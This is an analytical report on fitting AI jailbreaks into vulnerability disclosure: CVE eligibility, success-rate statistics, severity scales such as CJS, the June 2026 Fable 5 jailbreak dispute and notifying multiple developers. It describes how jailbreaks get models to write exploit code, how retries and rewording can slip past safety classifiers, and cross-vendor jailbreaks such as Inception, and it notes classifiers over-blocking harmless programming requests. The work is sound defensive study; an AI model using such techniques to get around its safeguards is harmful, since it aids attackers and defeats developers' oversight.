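The CVE Program's current rules forbid an organization from deciding whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology, and they list artificial intelligence as an example. The program's board held a workshop in spring 2024 to apply its draft rules to examples. Participants concluded that nothing prevented them from assigning identifiers to vulnerabilities in large language models, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024).

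This leaves open which model behaviors are vulnerabilities. In August 2024 the CVE Program's AI working group was still asking whether poor output should count as a vulnerability, and whether it should count if a company used a medical model for business questions. The group was also unsure how to record versions of a service that changes every day. It then surveyed its members about specific cases and got "surprisingly mixed results", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025). By October 2025 it had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the group told the board that most issues arise in applications rather than in models. NVIDIA's position is similar.

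Developers also usually get the first chance to assign CVE identifiers for their own products, because that chance goes to the CVE Numbering Authority whose remit best fits the product. OpenAI is a numbering authority, and its *CVE assignment policy* excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. Anthropic became one on July 28, 2026, according to Callahan's *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*.

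A developer's refusal is not final. If the problem is already public and the developer declines to assign an identifier or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organization called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the problem is still private and the developer denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder can open a dispute. The numbering authority must also let people request identifiers without agreeing to terms that would prevent publication, or it loses its right to decide first. A bounty with a permanent nondisclosure agreement would not meet that requirement.

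The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe a dispute over a reported issue that an unnamed vendor at first did not consider a vulnerability. A second numbering authority took the researcher's case to MITRE, the nonprofit that administers the Program, and eventually published the entry itself. Board members agreed that clearer records of such decisions would have prevented some of the confusion. They also complained that disputes take place in long email threads between organizations.

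A finder could probably use the same procedure to test whether a serious jailbreak qualifies. Under the rules, assigners who are still undecided after a good-faith effort should lean toward giving an identifier, so that people can at least discuss the problem under one name. If people come to agree about a new kind of problem, the Program must consider changing its rules.

### What a missing identifier costs

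Keller explains in *No CVE, no problem?* that security teams use CVE identifiers to match warnings, scanners and patches from different companies. These identifiers make it possible for CIRCL's page on the GitLab weakness to list the affected versions in a form that software can read, include an assessment from CISA, and offer notifications about further problems in the product.

A jailbreak without an identifier has no obvious place in an alert such as WaterISAC's weekly list. An ISAC could describe it in words, but members who received different descriptions might not realize they were about the same jailbreak. A company also couldn't easily check whether a supplier had dealt with it. CIRCL's copy of a related catalog of weakness types has an entry for prompt injection, but according to the catalog, jailbreaking may need a different category. So jailbreaks may lack a standard label for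 their type as well as an identifier for each case.

Still, an identifier would help less with a jailbreak than with SimpleHelp's fault. Scanners mostly look for vulnerable versions of installed software, and a company that uses a model over the internet has no copy to scan. Even for ordinary faults, Expel found that scanners covered only 44% of the Claude entries it tracks. The CVE rules also call for separate identifiers when products do not share the vulnerable code. A jailbreak that worked on four companies' models might therefore get four identifiers, which would defeat much of the purpose of a common name.

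*Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, recommends building new AI vulnerability standards into the CVE Program. This would at least keep everything in the system that defenders already use.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues propose a separate process, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, with its own catalog, Common Flaws and Exposures. They define a flaw as any unexpected model behavior that falls outside the model's stated intent and scope. Intent covers the model's purpose, its expected users and how well it should perform. Scope covers what the model is and is not supposed to do, including its known limitations. Under this definition, a biased hiring model or a chatbot that gives out weapon instructions can have a flaw even if nobody has attacked it.

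Developers would set out the intent and scope in an extended model card, a document that accompanies the model. A finder would report behavior that conflicts with the card, and automated checks would help reproduce it. If the developer and the finder disagreed, an independent panel would decide who was right. The authors think the panel is necessary because either side can mislead the public. A finder may collect a few shocking mistakes from a system that works well overall, and a developer may dismiss a valid report by claiming that the system's error rate is normal.

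Whether a behavior counts as a flaw under this definition depends heavily on what the developer writes about the model, so a developer could have fewer flaws by promising less. Suppose a model card describes "a general-purpose assistant that may sometimes produce unsuitable output", and a finder reports that the model explains how to make a nerve agent. The developer can reply that chemistry is a general purpose and that the card already mentions unsuitable output. Read literally, the definition would support the developer, because the behavior is neither unexpected nor clearly out of scope.

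The framework partly addresses this by letting the scope expand to cover common uses that the developer did not foresee, so a company couldn't exclude medical advice just because its model card never mentioned medicine. But a developer can know how people use a model without knowing which requests it should refuse.

The panel would therefore need evidence from outside the card. It could check the developer's usage policy, look at what the developer's bounties pay for, and try the request without the jailbreak. If the model refuses the plain request and answers the jailbroken one, the developer probably meant it to refuse. The CVE definition allows similar reasoning because it includes *implicit* policies. If a developer published no rules and trained no refusals, the panel would have to decide for itself what the model should not do, and the developer might well reject its authority to decide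 that.

In October 2025, CVE board members considered something similar for CVE disputes. Some suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision, while others preferred to show both positions in the entry and let readers judge.

### A rule for sorting reports

A CERT analyst doesn't have to wait for this argument to end, because taking a case and requesting a CVE identifier are separate decisions. The analyst could ask these questions in order and stop at the first yes:

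1. **Is there a coding error in the software around the model?** Treat it as an ordinary vulnerability and request a CVE identifier.
2. **Can an attacker read or change someone else's data, make the system take an unauthorized action, or stop it working?** Treat it as a vulnerability even if the cause is in the model, and request an identifier for the affected product. EchoLeak belongs here, as does a jailbreak that makes a bank's chatbot reveal another customer's balance.
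3. **Has someone tampered with the weights or the training data?** Record exactly which model file is affected, request an identifier for it and contact whoever distributes it.
4. **Does the report show how to get help that the developer's rules forbid or that the model normally refuses?** Record it as a model weakness under the CERT's own case number. Take the case if the help could contribute to serious harm or if the method works on more than one developer's model. Otherwise send it to the developer.
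5. **Does the report show a repeated pattern of harmful mistakes, such as bias, without an attacker?** Send the evidence to the developer and suggest a public database such as the AI Incident Database if the harm has already occurred. A single wrong answer needs only the product's feedback form.

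## Reproducing the report and grading its severity

An analyst could confirm the SimpleHelp fault in one attempt because the server either accepted a forged token or rejected it, and anyone with an affected version and the same setup would get the same result. But an analyst who copies a jailbreak from a report and tries it once may get a refusal even though the report is accurate.

A reported vulnerability in an AI model can be hard to reproduce, partly because most products generate text with some randomness. The developer of a hosted model can also change the model or its safety classifiers without telling anyone, so a prompt that worked on Monday may fail on Thursday. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that performance varies a lot with the prompts, the tools a model can use, the time it gets and the skill of the person using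 it.

Attacks can succeed much more often when a model has tools, such as the ability to run commands. In tests reported in the security vendor CLS Labs' *NIST AI RMF Playbook Contribution* (2026), attacks got past Claude Opus 4 in 16.2% of text-only tests and 38.9% of tests with tools. For Meta's Llama 3.3-70B, the figures were 7.5% and 42.6%. These are one vendor's numbers and the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere, but an analyst who tested only the chat window could badly underestimate the danger to a company that runs the model as an agent.

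The analyst therefore has to measure how often a jailbreak works, and under what conditions.

### Estimating a success rate

Suppose an analyst runs a reported jailbreak 40 times and gets the forbidden answer 12 times. The observed success rate is 30%, but another 40 tries would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson method, a standard way to estimate a proportion from a small sample, gives a 95% interval of about 18% to 45%. If analysts repeated this procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

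A developer can easily miss such a jailbreak in a few quick tries. If it works 30% of the time, a developer who stops after three tries has about a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of seeing only failures and closing a valid report as impossible to reproduce. With ten tries, that chance falls below 3%. Companies that exclude AI problems because they are hard to reproduce might reject this jailbreak, even though an attacker would need only three or four tries on average to make it work.

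The interval can be too narrow if the tries repeat a few requests. For example, if the 40 tries consisted of four requests made ten times each, one request might succeed every time, another twice, and the other two never. The total would still be 12, but "30%" would describe none of the four requests well. The analyst would have tested only four requests, so the uncertainty about a fifth would be much wider than 18% to 45%. It is better to report the count for each request as well as the total.

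How the finder chose when to stop also matters. Someone who keeps trying until a jailbreak works and then sends a screenshot has shown that it can work. Recipients can't estimate its success rate from the screenshot unless the finder also reports the failed attempts.

### What counts as a success

Two analysts can read the same 40 answers and count different numbers of successes. Researchers often use another AI model as the judge, and its instructions affect the result. In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026), the judge counts any attempt to answer as a success, even if the answer is incomplete or incorrect. This is a sensible test of whether a refusal failed but a poor measure of danger, because wrong instructions for making a weapon may be useless.

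Other methods give partial credit. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) compares several judges. Some give a plain yes or no, others divide the request into smaller questions and score the answer to each, and some also look up facts to check whether the answer is true. The paper's own method counts any answer scoring above 0.25 as a successful jailbreak. Raising that threshold would lower the success rate without changing the model.

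Human experts are the most accurate judges, according to *JADES* (2025), but they cost too much to use on thousands of answers. *JADES* also warns against shortcuts such as searching for the word "sure", since a model can write "sure" and then say nothing harmful. A CERT could reasonably use an AI judge to count how often the model tried to help and ask an expert to read a sample of those answers. In the example, the analyst might find that the model tried to help 12 times and gave accurate help three times. The report should include both numbers, because how often a model tries to help doesn't show how often its help is accurate.

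The analyst also needs to know how often the model complies without the jailbreak. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, measures a model's resistance to jailbreaks by testing it first without an attack and then with one, using the same judge both times. The difference is the attack's effect. If a model already answers 25% of harmful requests without a jailbreak, one that raises the rate to 30% is a minor finding, and the developer's main problem is weak refusal training.

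### What a report needs to record

For someone else to repeat the test, the finder or the analyst should record:

- **The model and the date.** This means the exact version if the product shows one, and the date and time of the test, because the developer may change a hosted model without changing its name.
- **The access route.** This could be the developer's own app, a programming interface, a cloud provider or a deployer's product. The report should also say which tools the model had.
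- **The settings.** These include the amount of randomness, any instructions that came before the conversation, and whether the product remembered earlier chats.
- **The exact inputs.** The wording of the whole conversation matters, and the finder should send it through a secure channel.
- **Every try.** The failures are needed to calculate a rate, along with the number of different requests and the rule for stopping.
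- **The test for success.** This includes who or what judged the answers, the threshold, and how the model responded to the plain requests.
- **Any intervention by a safeguard.** The finder should note blocked answers, account warnings and switches to a different model.

Finders can easily misidentify the model that produced an answer. When Anthropic's classifiers block a request to Claude Fable 5, the product notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A finder who overlooks the notice could report an answer from Opus 4.8 as a failure of Fable 5.

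### Retesting after a fix

Suppose the developer updates a classifier, and the analyst then runs the jailbreak 300 times without success. The fix has clearly helped, since a jailbreak with a 30% success rate would have worked about 90 times. But the analyst still cannot rule out a success rate of up to about 1% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 1%, 300 independent tries would all fail with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%.

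This figure is roughly three divided by the number of tries. After 40 failures in a row, the limit is a little over 7%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tries. The analyst should decide on the number of tries before the retest, because "it no longer works" after five tries means very little.

A 1% success rate can matter a great deal to an attacker who has time to retry. The chance of at least one success in n independent tries, each with success probability p, is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, this is about 63% for 100 tries and about 95% for 300.

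The formula assumes that the tries are independent, and in practice they often aren't:

- A classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same text will block the hundredth copy of a request just as it blocked the first. Retrying that request gains the attacker nothing.
- A 1% average may come from one wording in a hundred that always works. Someone who repeats a single wording will probably never succeed, while someone who tries all hundred wordings certainly will.
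- Attackers can learn from refusals and improve their next attempt, so that the chance of success rises as they go.
- The developer may close the account. If that happens after 20 tries, a 1% jailbreak has had only about an 18% chance of working, though the attacker may be able to open another account.

For the same reasons, a retest should include new wordings and requests as well as the original ones. Running the reported prompt three hundred times would mainly show that the developer has blocked it.

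### Where CVSS does not fit

An analyst cannot tell from a measured rate how much harm a jailbreak could cause. Security teams usually grade software faults with CVSS. Its questions had clear answers for SimpleHelp's fault, and those answers produced a score of 10.0.

Some of those questions also work for a jailbreak. The attacker acts over a network, needs at most an ordinary account and does not have to trick anyone into clicking on a link. But the questions about impact, like the first half of the CVE definition, concern only confidentiality, integrity and availability. An assessor would have to answer "none" to each of them for a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, so the score would be 0.

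CVSS also has no metric for an attack's success rate. An assessor can record that an attack is complex, but not that it works in 30% of tries. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* from FIRST, which maintains the standard, describes the base metrics as "constant over time and across user environments". A jailbreak's danger can change in a day, when the developer updates a classifier or someone posts the prompt online. Other CVSS metrics, for current threats and local conditions, could record some of this, but they adjust a base score that does not measure the main harm.

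Even for software, a severity score alone is a poor guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber explains that security teams now combine CVSS with other tools, such as EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. SSVC is a decision framework that accounts for an organization's own circumstances, and CISA has ordered US federal agencies to use it instead of CVSS to decide how urgently to apply fixes.

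### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic is drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only jailbreaks that unlock hacking ability. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

The assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

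| Axis | What the assessor judges | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Available tools or weaker models can do the same | The answers match an expert's work or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many different hacking tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
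| Ease of weaponization | How much human effort it takes to get from the known technique to a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The severity grade depends partly on how skilled an attacker must be, with hacking skill covered under capability gain and skill at using language models under ease of weaponization. A jailbreak that helps only beginners scores lower on capability gain than one that helps professionals. That score also falls if the model produces many false leads and the attacker needs expert knowledge to pick out the good ones.

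The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. If the score for capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. The assessor can raise the calculated level but never lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it. The jailbreak might have revealed a serious unknown vulnerability in widely used software, the developer might have no quick way to stop it, or it might become more dangerous when combined with another open finding.

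*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the severity scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behavior across many hacking tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, is CJS-0.

The addition and the zero rule make sense together. If each point stands for a several-fold increase in danger, adding points is roughly like multiplying the dangers. But a zero doesn't lower the total, so without the zero rule, a public and easy jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still get a high score.

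The rule also puts great weight on whether the capability gain is scored zero or one. A jailbreak might be easy for anyone to find online, work on the first try and cover many tasks. It is informational if the gain is zero, but a gain of one could put it several levels higher because it scores high on every other axis. Most serious disagreements will probably be about whether an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

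Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's capability gain depends on when it is used. Log4Shell is a fault in Log4j, a logging component that much other software uses. Its CVSS score is 10, and about 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered it in 2021, according to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*. Anthropic first imagines a jailbreak that makes a model find the fault in December 2021, when no other tool could, so the capability gain is large. It then imagines a jailbreak that makes a present-day model find the same fault. The capability gain is now zero because every scanner detects the fault, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

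Log4Shell keeps its CVSS score of 10 because an unpatched server is as exposed as it ever was. CJS instead grades the jailbreak by what it adds to an attacker's abilities on the day of the assessment. This is reasonable because, as Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) observes, an advanced capability today may be commonplace later. But a CJS grade is almost meaningless without a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. The moving baseline could also excuse a general decline in safety. If several developers release models that help with the same attack, a jailbreak of any one of them scores zero, even though together the models have made attackers more capable.

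The draft has other gaps. Breadth refers to the number of hacking tasks, not the number of models, so a jailbreak gets no extra points for working on four companies' products. A coordinator would want to know first which products are affected. Discoverability depends partly on how the finder behaves, so a jailbreak reported in confidence will be graded lower than one posted publicly. If a bounty paid by CJS level, this would discourage private reports.

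It is also unclear how the scale should treat a jailbreak with a low success rate. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a jailbreak needing many retries should score low for ease of weaponization. But that axis measures human effort, and an attacker can write a program that retries a prompt automatically. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time may therefore need very little human effort, unless the developer's account monitoring stops the retries.

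Resilient Cyber's main criticism is that the scale leaves out where the model is running. A jailbreak in a customer service chatbot is a very different problem from the same jailbreak in an agent that can change a company's live systems. This is fair, although a developer grading a jailbreak can't know how every customer uses the model. Deployers would have to adjust the grade for their own use, and Resilient Cyber doubts that most will, because most never adjusted CVSS scores that way.

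The newsletter also argues that the companies whose models are being assessed should not own the scale. It prefers OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance and is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. That system covers more kinds of AI weakness and had reached version 0.8. The newsletter discloses that its author is a founding member of the project.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a different scale, from 0 to 10, that gives 40% of its weight to the number of vendors and models affected, 30% to how flexibly the technique works across subjects, and 30% to what the model produces. A jailbreak with the widest possible reach would therefore get at least four points, whatever the model produced. The same jailbreak might get zero under CJS, so any agency passing on grades would have to name the scale it used.

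In late November 2026, five months after publishing CJS, Anthropic still called it an early draft.

### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic wrote the scale after a dispute about a single jailbreak took its newest model offline for almost three weeks.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work. Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. They had found narrower ones. The British institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from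 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities in software. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. A call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and worries about Chinese access to Mythos alarmed the Trump administration, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

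On the afternoon of June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. CNAS also says the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

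The parties described the jailbreak differently. The administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. CNAS wrote that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

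Amazon's account has come out mostly through other people. Several people who knew of the company's concerns told Axios they were mainly about Fable 5's ability to write "proofs of concept", short programs that show a vulnerability is real. Security teams routinely use such programs, and attackers can build on them.

Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, read a copy of Amazon's findings, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes her description of the test on his blog (Willison, 2026). She says Amazon's researchers tried Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model on open-source code with known vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted some. Using vulnerabilities they already knew about was a sensible way to tell real discoveries from false alarms, but it could not show that the jailbroken model would find serious unknown ones, which was the ability the government had most reason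 to fear. Moussouris also reported that the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into working test programs, which would lower the score for ease of weaponization on the CJS scale.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All the models Anthropic tested, including the much smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could match Fable 5 on the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed none of the hacking ability that set Mythos 5 apart.

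This is the most useful evidence in the dispute, because anyone with access to those models and Amazon's report could check it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved, also said the findings did not appear to be unique to Anthropic's models. He organized an open letter in which nearly 150 security leaders asked the government to reverse its decision. Moussouris said the prompts supported defensive work and did not amount to mass exploitation of the model.

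Still, Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as routine defensive work is a little too generous. The company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it said the jailbreak had reached only into this "safety margin". But the list of uses Anthropic published in early July puts exploit development in a high-risk group that Fable 5 should refuse, and writing even one demonstration exploit seems to belong in that group. The safeguard probably failed on something it was meant to stop, but the failure gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from a weaker model. Much of the argument in June came from confusing whether the safeguard failed with whether the failure helped attackers.

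Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. The company said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that whatever got through was not detailed enough to help an attacker. It did not say how many tries the figure was based on. Even a 1% success rate can be enough for an attacker who keeps retrying, so whether the responses that get through contain useful detail matters as much as the percentage. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted this when she said any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

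Anthropic says that researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber says that CAISI also independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not claim this in its announcement.

The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the export controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

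Under CJS, the Amazon jailbreak would get a capability gain of zero based on Anthropic's tests on other models, and the grading would stop there. That result conveniently settles the dispute in favor of Anthropic, which made the scale public only after the dispute. But CNAS had independently proposed something similar four days earlier. It would grade a jailbreak on how many kinds of request it works on, whether it lasts through long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people could obtain it. Its system would also grade help already available elsewhere as low severity.

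### Whether a CERT could do the grading

A CERT already has some of the necessary skills. CERT/CC's analysts verify reports before taking a case, and they could run a prompt several hundred times and count the results without difficulty. For a hacking jailbreak, they could also judge whether the model's answers would help a competent attacker. They could have repeated Anthropic's comparison in June and told the government and the public what they found.

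A CERT's analysts would need better access than an ordinary customer has. A developer's monitoring might close an account that sent the same forbidden request 300 times, so the CERT would need written permission and a protected account. It would also need the developer to keep the reported version available in case a fix was released before testing was complete. A special account may have slightly different safeguards from the public product, so the analysts should run some of their tests through an ordinary account.

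To grade capability gain, the assessor must try the same task on the reported model, on other models and on existing security tools, and must know what experts can do without any of them. Few CERTs could do that for biology or chemistry. Government testing bodies are closer to having the right staff. According to CNAS, the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours. CAISI had examined Fable 5's safeguards within the month.

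Dangerous answers are another obstacle. An analyst who successfully tests a weapons jailbreak will have weapon instructions on a computer, perhaps in a university office. The CERT would need legal permission to create and keep such material, secure storage for it, and a rule for when to delete it. To reduce the risk, CERT staff could run the tests and see only whether the model had refused, while a few cleared specialists judged whether the answers were accurate. The specialists would not need to know how the jailbreak worked.

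Some uncertainty would remain even then. CSIS points out that safe tests cannot fully reproduce an advanced laboratory, a classified network or a real crisis, and argues that evaluators should publish the limits of their results along with the scores.

CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks along with variations, test them on models from across the industry, grade their severity and decide what to make public. These agencies have the experts and can handle secret material. But CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls on Fable 5, and an intelligence agency may want to keep a good hacking technique to itself. The executive order of June 2 also created a federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which would probably sort reports about jailbreaks too. Axios reports doubts about whether the administration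 has enough security experts left to run it well.

### Grading by the developer or by an outsider

The developer can usually grade a jailbreak fastest because it has the exact model version, the logs and the staff who built the classifiers. It can compare the public product with the same model without safeguards. Unlike an outsider, it can also check whether anyone else has already used the jailbreak.

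But a developer has reason to give a reported vulnerability a low severity grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that AI companies like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing, and admitting to a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. The companies also use different, mostly unpublished standards, so a finding that gets the top grade from one may hardly interest another, and the finder has no way to contest either grade.

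Outsiders have interests as well. A finder gains money or reputation from a high grade, and a government official may prefer overreacting to being blamed for an attack. In June the public evidence supported the developer's low estimate better than the government's alarm. Anthropic had brought in an outside security researcher to help assess Amazon's concerns, but the administration dismissed the person as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. An expert whom one side chooses in the middle of a dispute will have trouble persuading the other, however good the analysis.

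That is a good reason to appoint the outside assessor in advance. The developer could then provide access and its test results within days, and the assessor could repeat enough tests to check those results before grading the severity. If the two disagreed on the grade, they could publish both grades and the number of attempts each was based on.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS and want similar scales for other catastrophic risks. In the medium term, they would have their proposed clearinghouse grade severity, with outside specialists checking the most serious answers. Until the clearinghouse exists, they would let a finder appeal to an independent expert, who would apply the developer's published standards. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to publish how often it did so.

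## Notifying every affected developer

The SimpleHelp vulnerability required only one notification. But a jailbreak that an analyst has confirmed on one company's chatbot may also work on seven other companies' chatbots, and the person who found it may have tested only the first.

CERT/CC describes disclosure in its guide as a loop in which people keep asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one. For software, the people to tell are often the vendors that use a shared component. Any product that contained an affected version of Log4j, for example, could be vulnerable to Log4Shell, and each vendor could search its own files for that version. A coordinator notifies the vendors it knows about, asks each to check its products for the same code, and adds others as they turn up, though the list may be long and incomplete.

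Because a jailbreak has no piece of code to search for, the coordinator has to find out which other models the technique works on, which products contain those models, and who is running copies that the developer no longer controls.

### Jailbreaks that work on unrelated models

Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that strings of text tuned against open models could also get past the refusals of other companies' commercial chatbots. CERT/CC's public note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked with almost exactly the same wording on most of the leading chatbots. The first, called Inception, affected eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The second affected all of these except Meta AI.

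Most of these services ran on models that different companies had trained separately, but the companies had probably used much of the same public text and similar examples of what to refuse, so their models' refusals may well have had similar gaps. A coordinator still can't infer from this which models a new jailbreak will affect, because one developer's safety classifier may block a request that another's lets through. The difference between the two lists also suggests that even a widely shared weakness may not affect every model.

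The note is weak evidence of how often jailbreaks transfer. CERT/CC gave no success rates or model versions, and a jailbreak that worked on only one company's model would not have led to a note about eight services. But the case does show that a coordinator who learns of a jailbreak in one developer's product should test it on other developers' products before deciding whom to notify.

An analyst may need to try a jailbreak many times on each service to find every affected developer. Suppose a jailbreak works 30% of the time on each of eight services, and each try is independent. If the analyst tries it ten times on each, there is about a 20% chance that at least one service will refuse every time and its developer will be left off the list. With 20 tries on each service, the chance falls below 1%. But if the jailbreak works only 5% of the time on one of them, 20 tries will still miss that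 service about 36% of the time. The coordinator should therefore record "no success in 20 tries" rather than "not affected", which for ordinary software usually means that the product doesn't contain the faulty code.

The analyst also needs a working exploit to run. *Securing AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, argued that people who disclose machine learning vulnerabilities should make a greater effort to provide one. A general description of a jailbreak may be enough for the developer who already has the logs, but a coordinator can't use it to test seven other services. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* adds that analysts can often see only what goes into an AI system and what comes out. If a service refuses, they may be unable to tell whether the model resisted the jailbreak or a classifier happened to recognize the wording. If it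 was the classifier, a slightly reworded jailbreak might still work, and the developer would need to be notified after all.

Finders mostly don't notify every affected developer themselves. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at CERT/CC's parent institute, said that reports of AI flaws often go to a single vendor. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* quotes her as saying that the person reporting a problem is "not looking across all the vendors and third-party integrators", meaning deployers. Testing each extra service carries legal risk, so finders aren't at fault for this.

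If a jailbreak works on every developer's models with nearly the same wording, the evidence sent to one developer is also a working attack on its competitors' products. The coordinator can limit this risk by notifying every developer on the same day and leaving the harmful answers out of the notices.

### The same model in many products

When a jailbreak affects a model that customers reach over the internet, the coordinator can often leave deployers out of the first round of notifications. If the developer retrains the model or updates a classifier that every customer's requests pass through, the change reaches the products built on the model. A clothing store with a chatbot, for example, would get the change without needing a copy of the jailbreak.

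Notifying only the model's developer doesn't work if the safeguard belongs to the deployer. A bank may have put its own filter in front of the model, or a cloud provider may run the model with different classifiers from the developer's. For prompt injection, the coordinator usually has to tell the deployer as well, because the damage depends on what the product can do with the user's mail or files. Two products built on one model can therefore need different treatment, and the coordinator may have to test both.

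Companies may also disagree about who is responsible for a vulnerability. A developer can blame the deployer for removing a protection, while the deployer says it bought a model that was supposed to refuse harmful requests. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper on AI and vulnerability disclosure, includes among the harder unsolved problems getting the right organization to take ownership of a vulnerability. It proposes an independent third party to monitor reports of AI security incidents and advise those affected. The paper also predicts that AI agents will make the existing shortcomings worse. That seems likely, because an agent may combine one company's model, another's software and a third's data, and each company can reasonably blame the others.

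Many deployers would be hard to reach even if everyone agreed. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Piao and colleagues, divides the 264 vendors into three groups. Only 16% say which AI problems they accept or exclude, and these are mostly companies that provide models. Another 44%, often makers of generative AI applications, don't mention AI in their policies. The remaining 39%, commonly data science firms, either dismiss reports about AI or have no way to receive them. So a coordinator can expect the model's developer to have someone who has at least thought about such reports, but companies that have built the model into a product are much less likely to.

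An email address may not be enough either. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), recommends an interface through which the person reporting a flaw can stay in contact while the company reproduces and fixes it. Many companies offer only an email address, which does not support that. Without such an interface, a coordinator dealing with eight companies has eight email threads and no easy way to see which companies have read which messages.

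CERT/CC has had similar trouble with makers of internet-connected devices. Some vendors were too small or new to have a security response team. Others knew their own trade well but had not considered the consequences of connecting their products to a network. CERT/CC says such companies often go through something like the stages of grief after a first report, starting with denial. A maker of medical or farm equipment that has just added a language model may be in the same position. It may also have received the model as a file that it can't inspect with its usual tools.

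Open-weight models are the hardest to trace because anyone can download one, run it privately, train it further and pass it on under another name. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can put a warning on the original model's page, but it can't tell a coordinator that a hospital's contractor installed a renamed copy. DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral AI, three of the companies in CERT/CC's 2025 note, have released open-weight models. Changes to their hosted chatbots don't affect the downloaded copies.

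A coordinator could reach companies it doesn't know about by letting them sign up in advance. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that a coordination center label each report and send it to whoever subscribes to the label. Meta could subscribe to "Llama 3.3", for example, and a government agency could subscribe to reports with an impact on cybersecurity. A contractor that had installed Llama 3.3 could presumably subscribe too, without having to say publicly what it used the model for.

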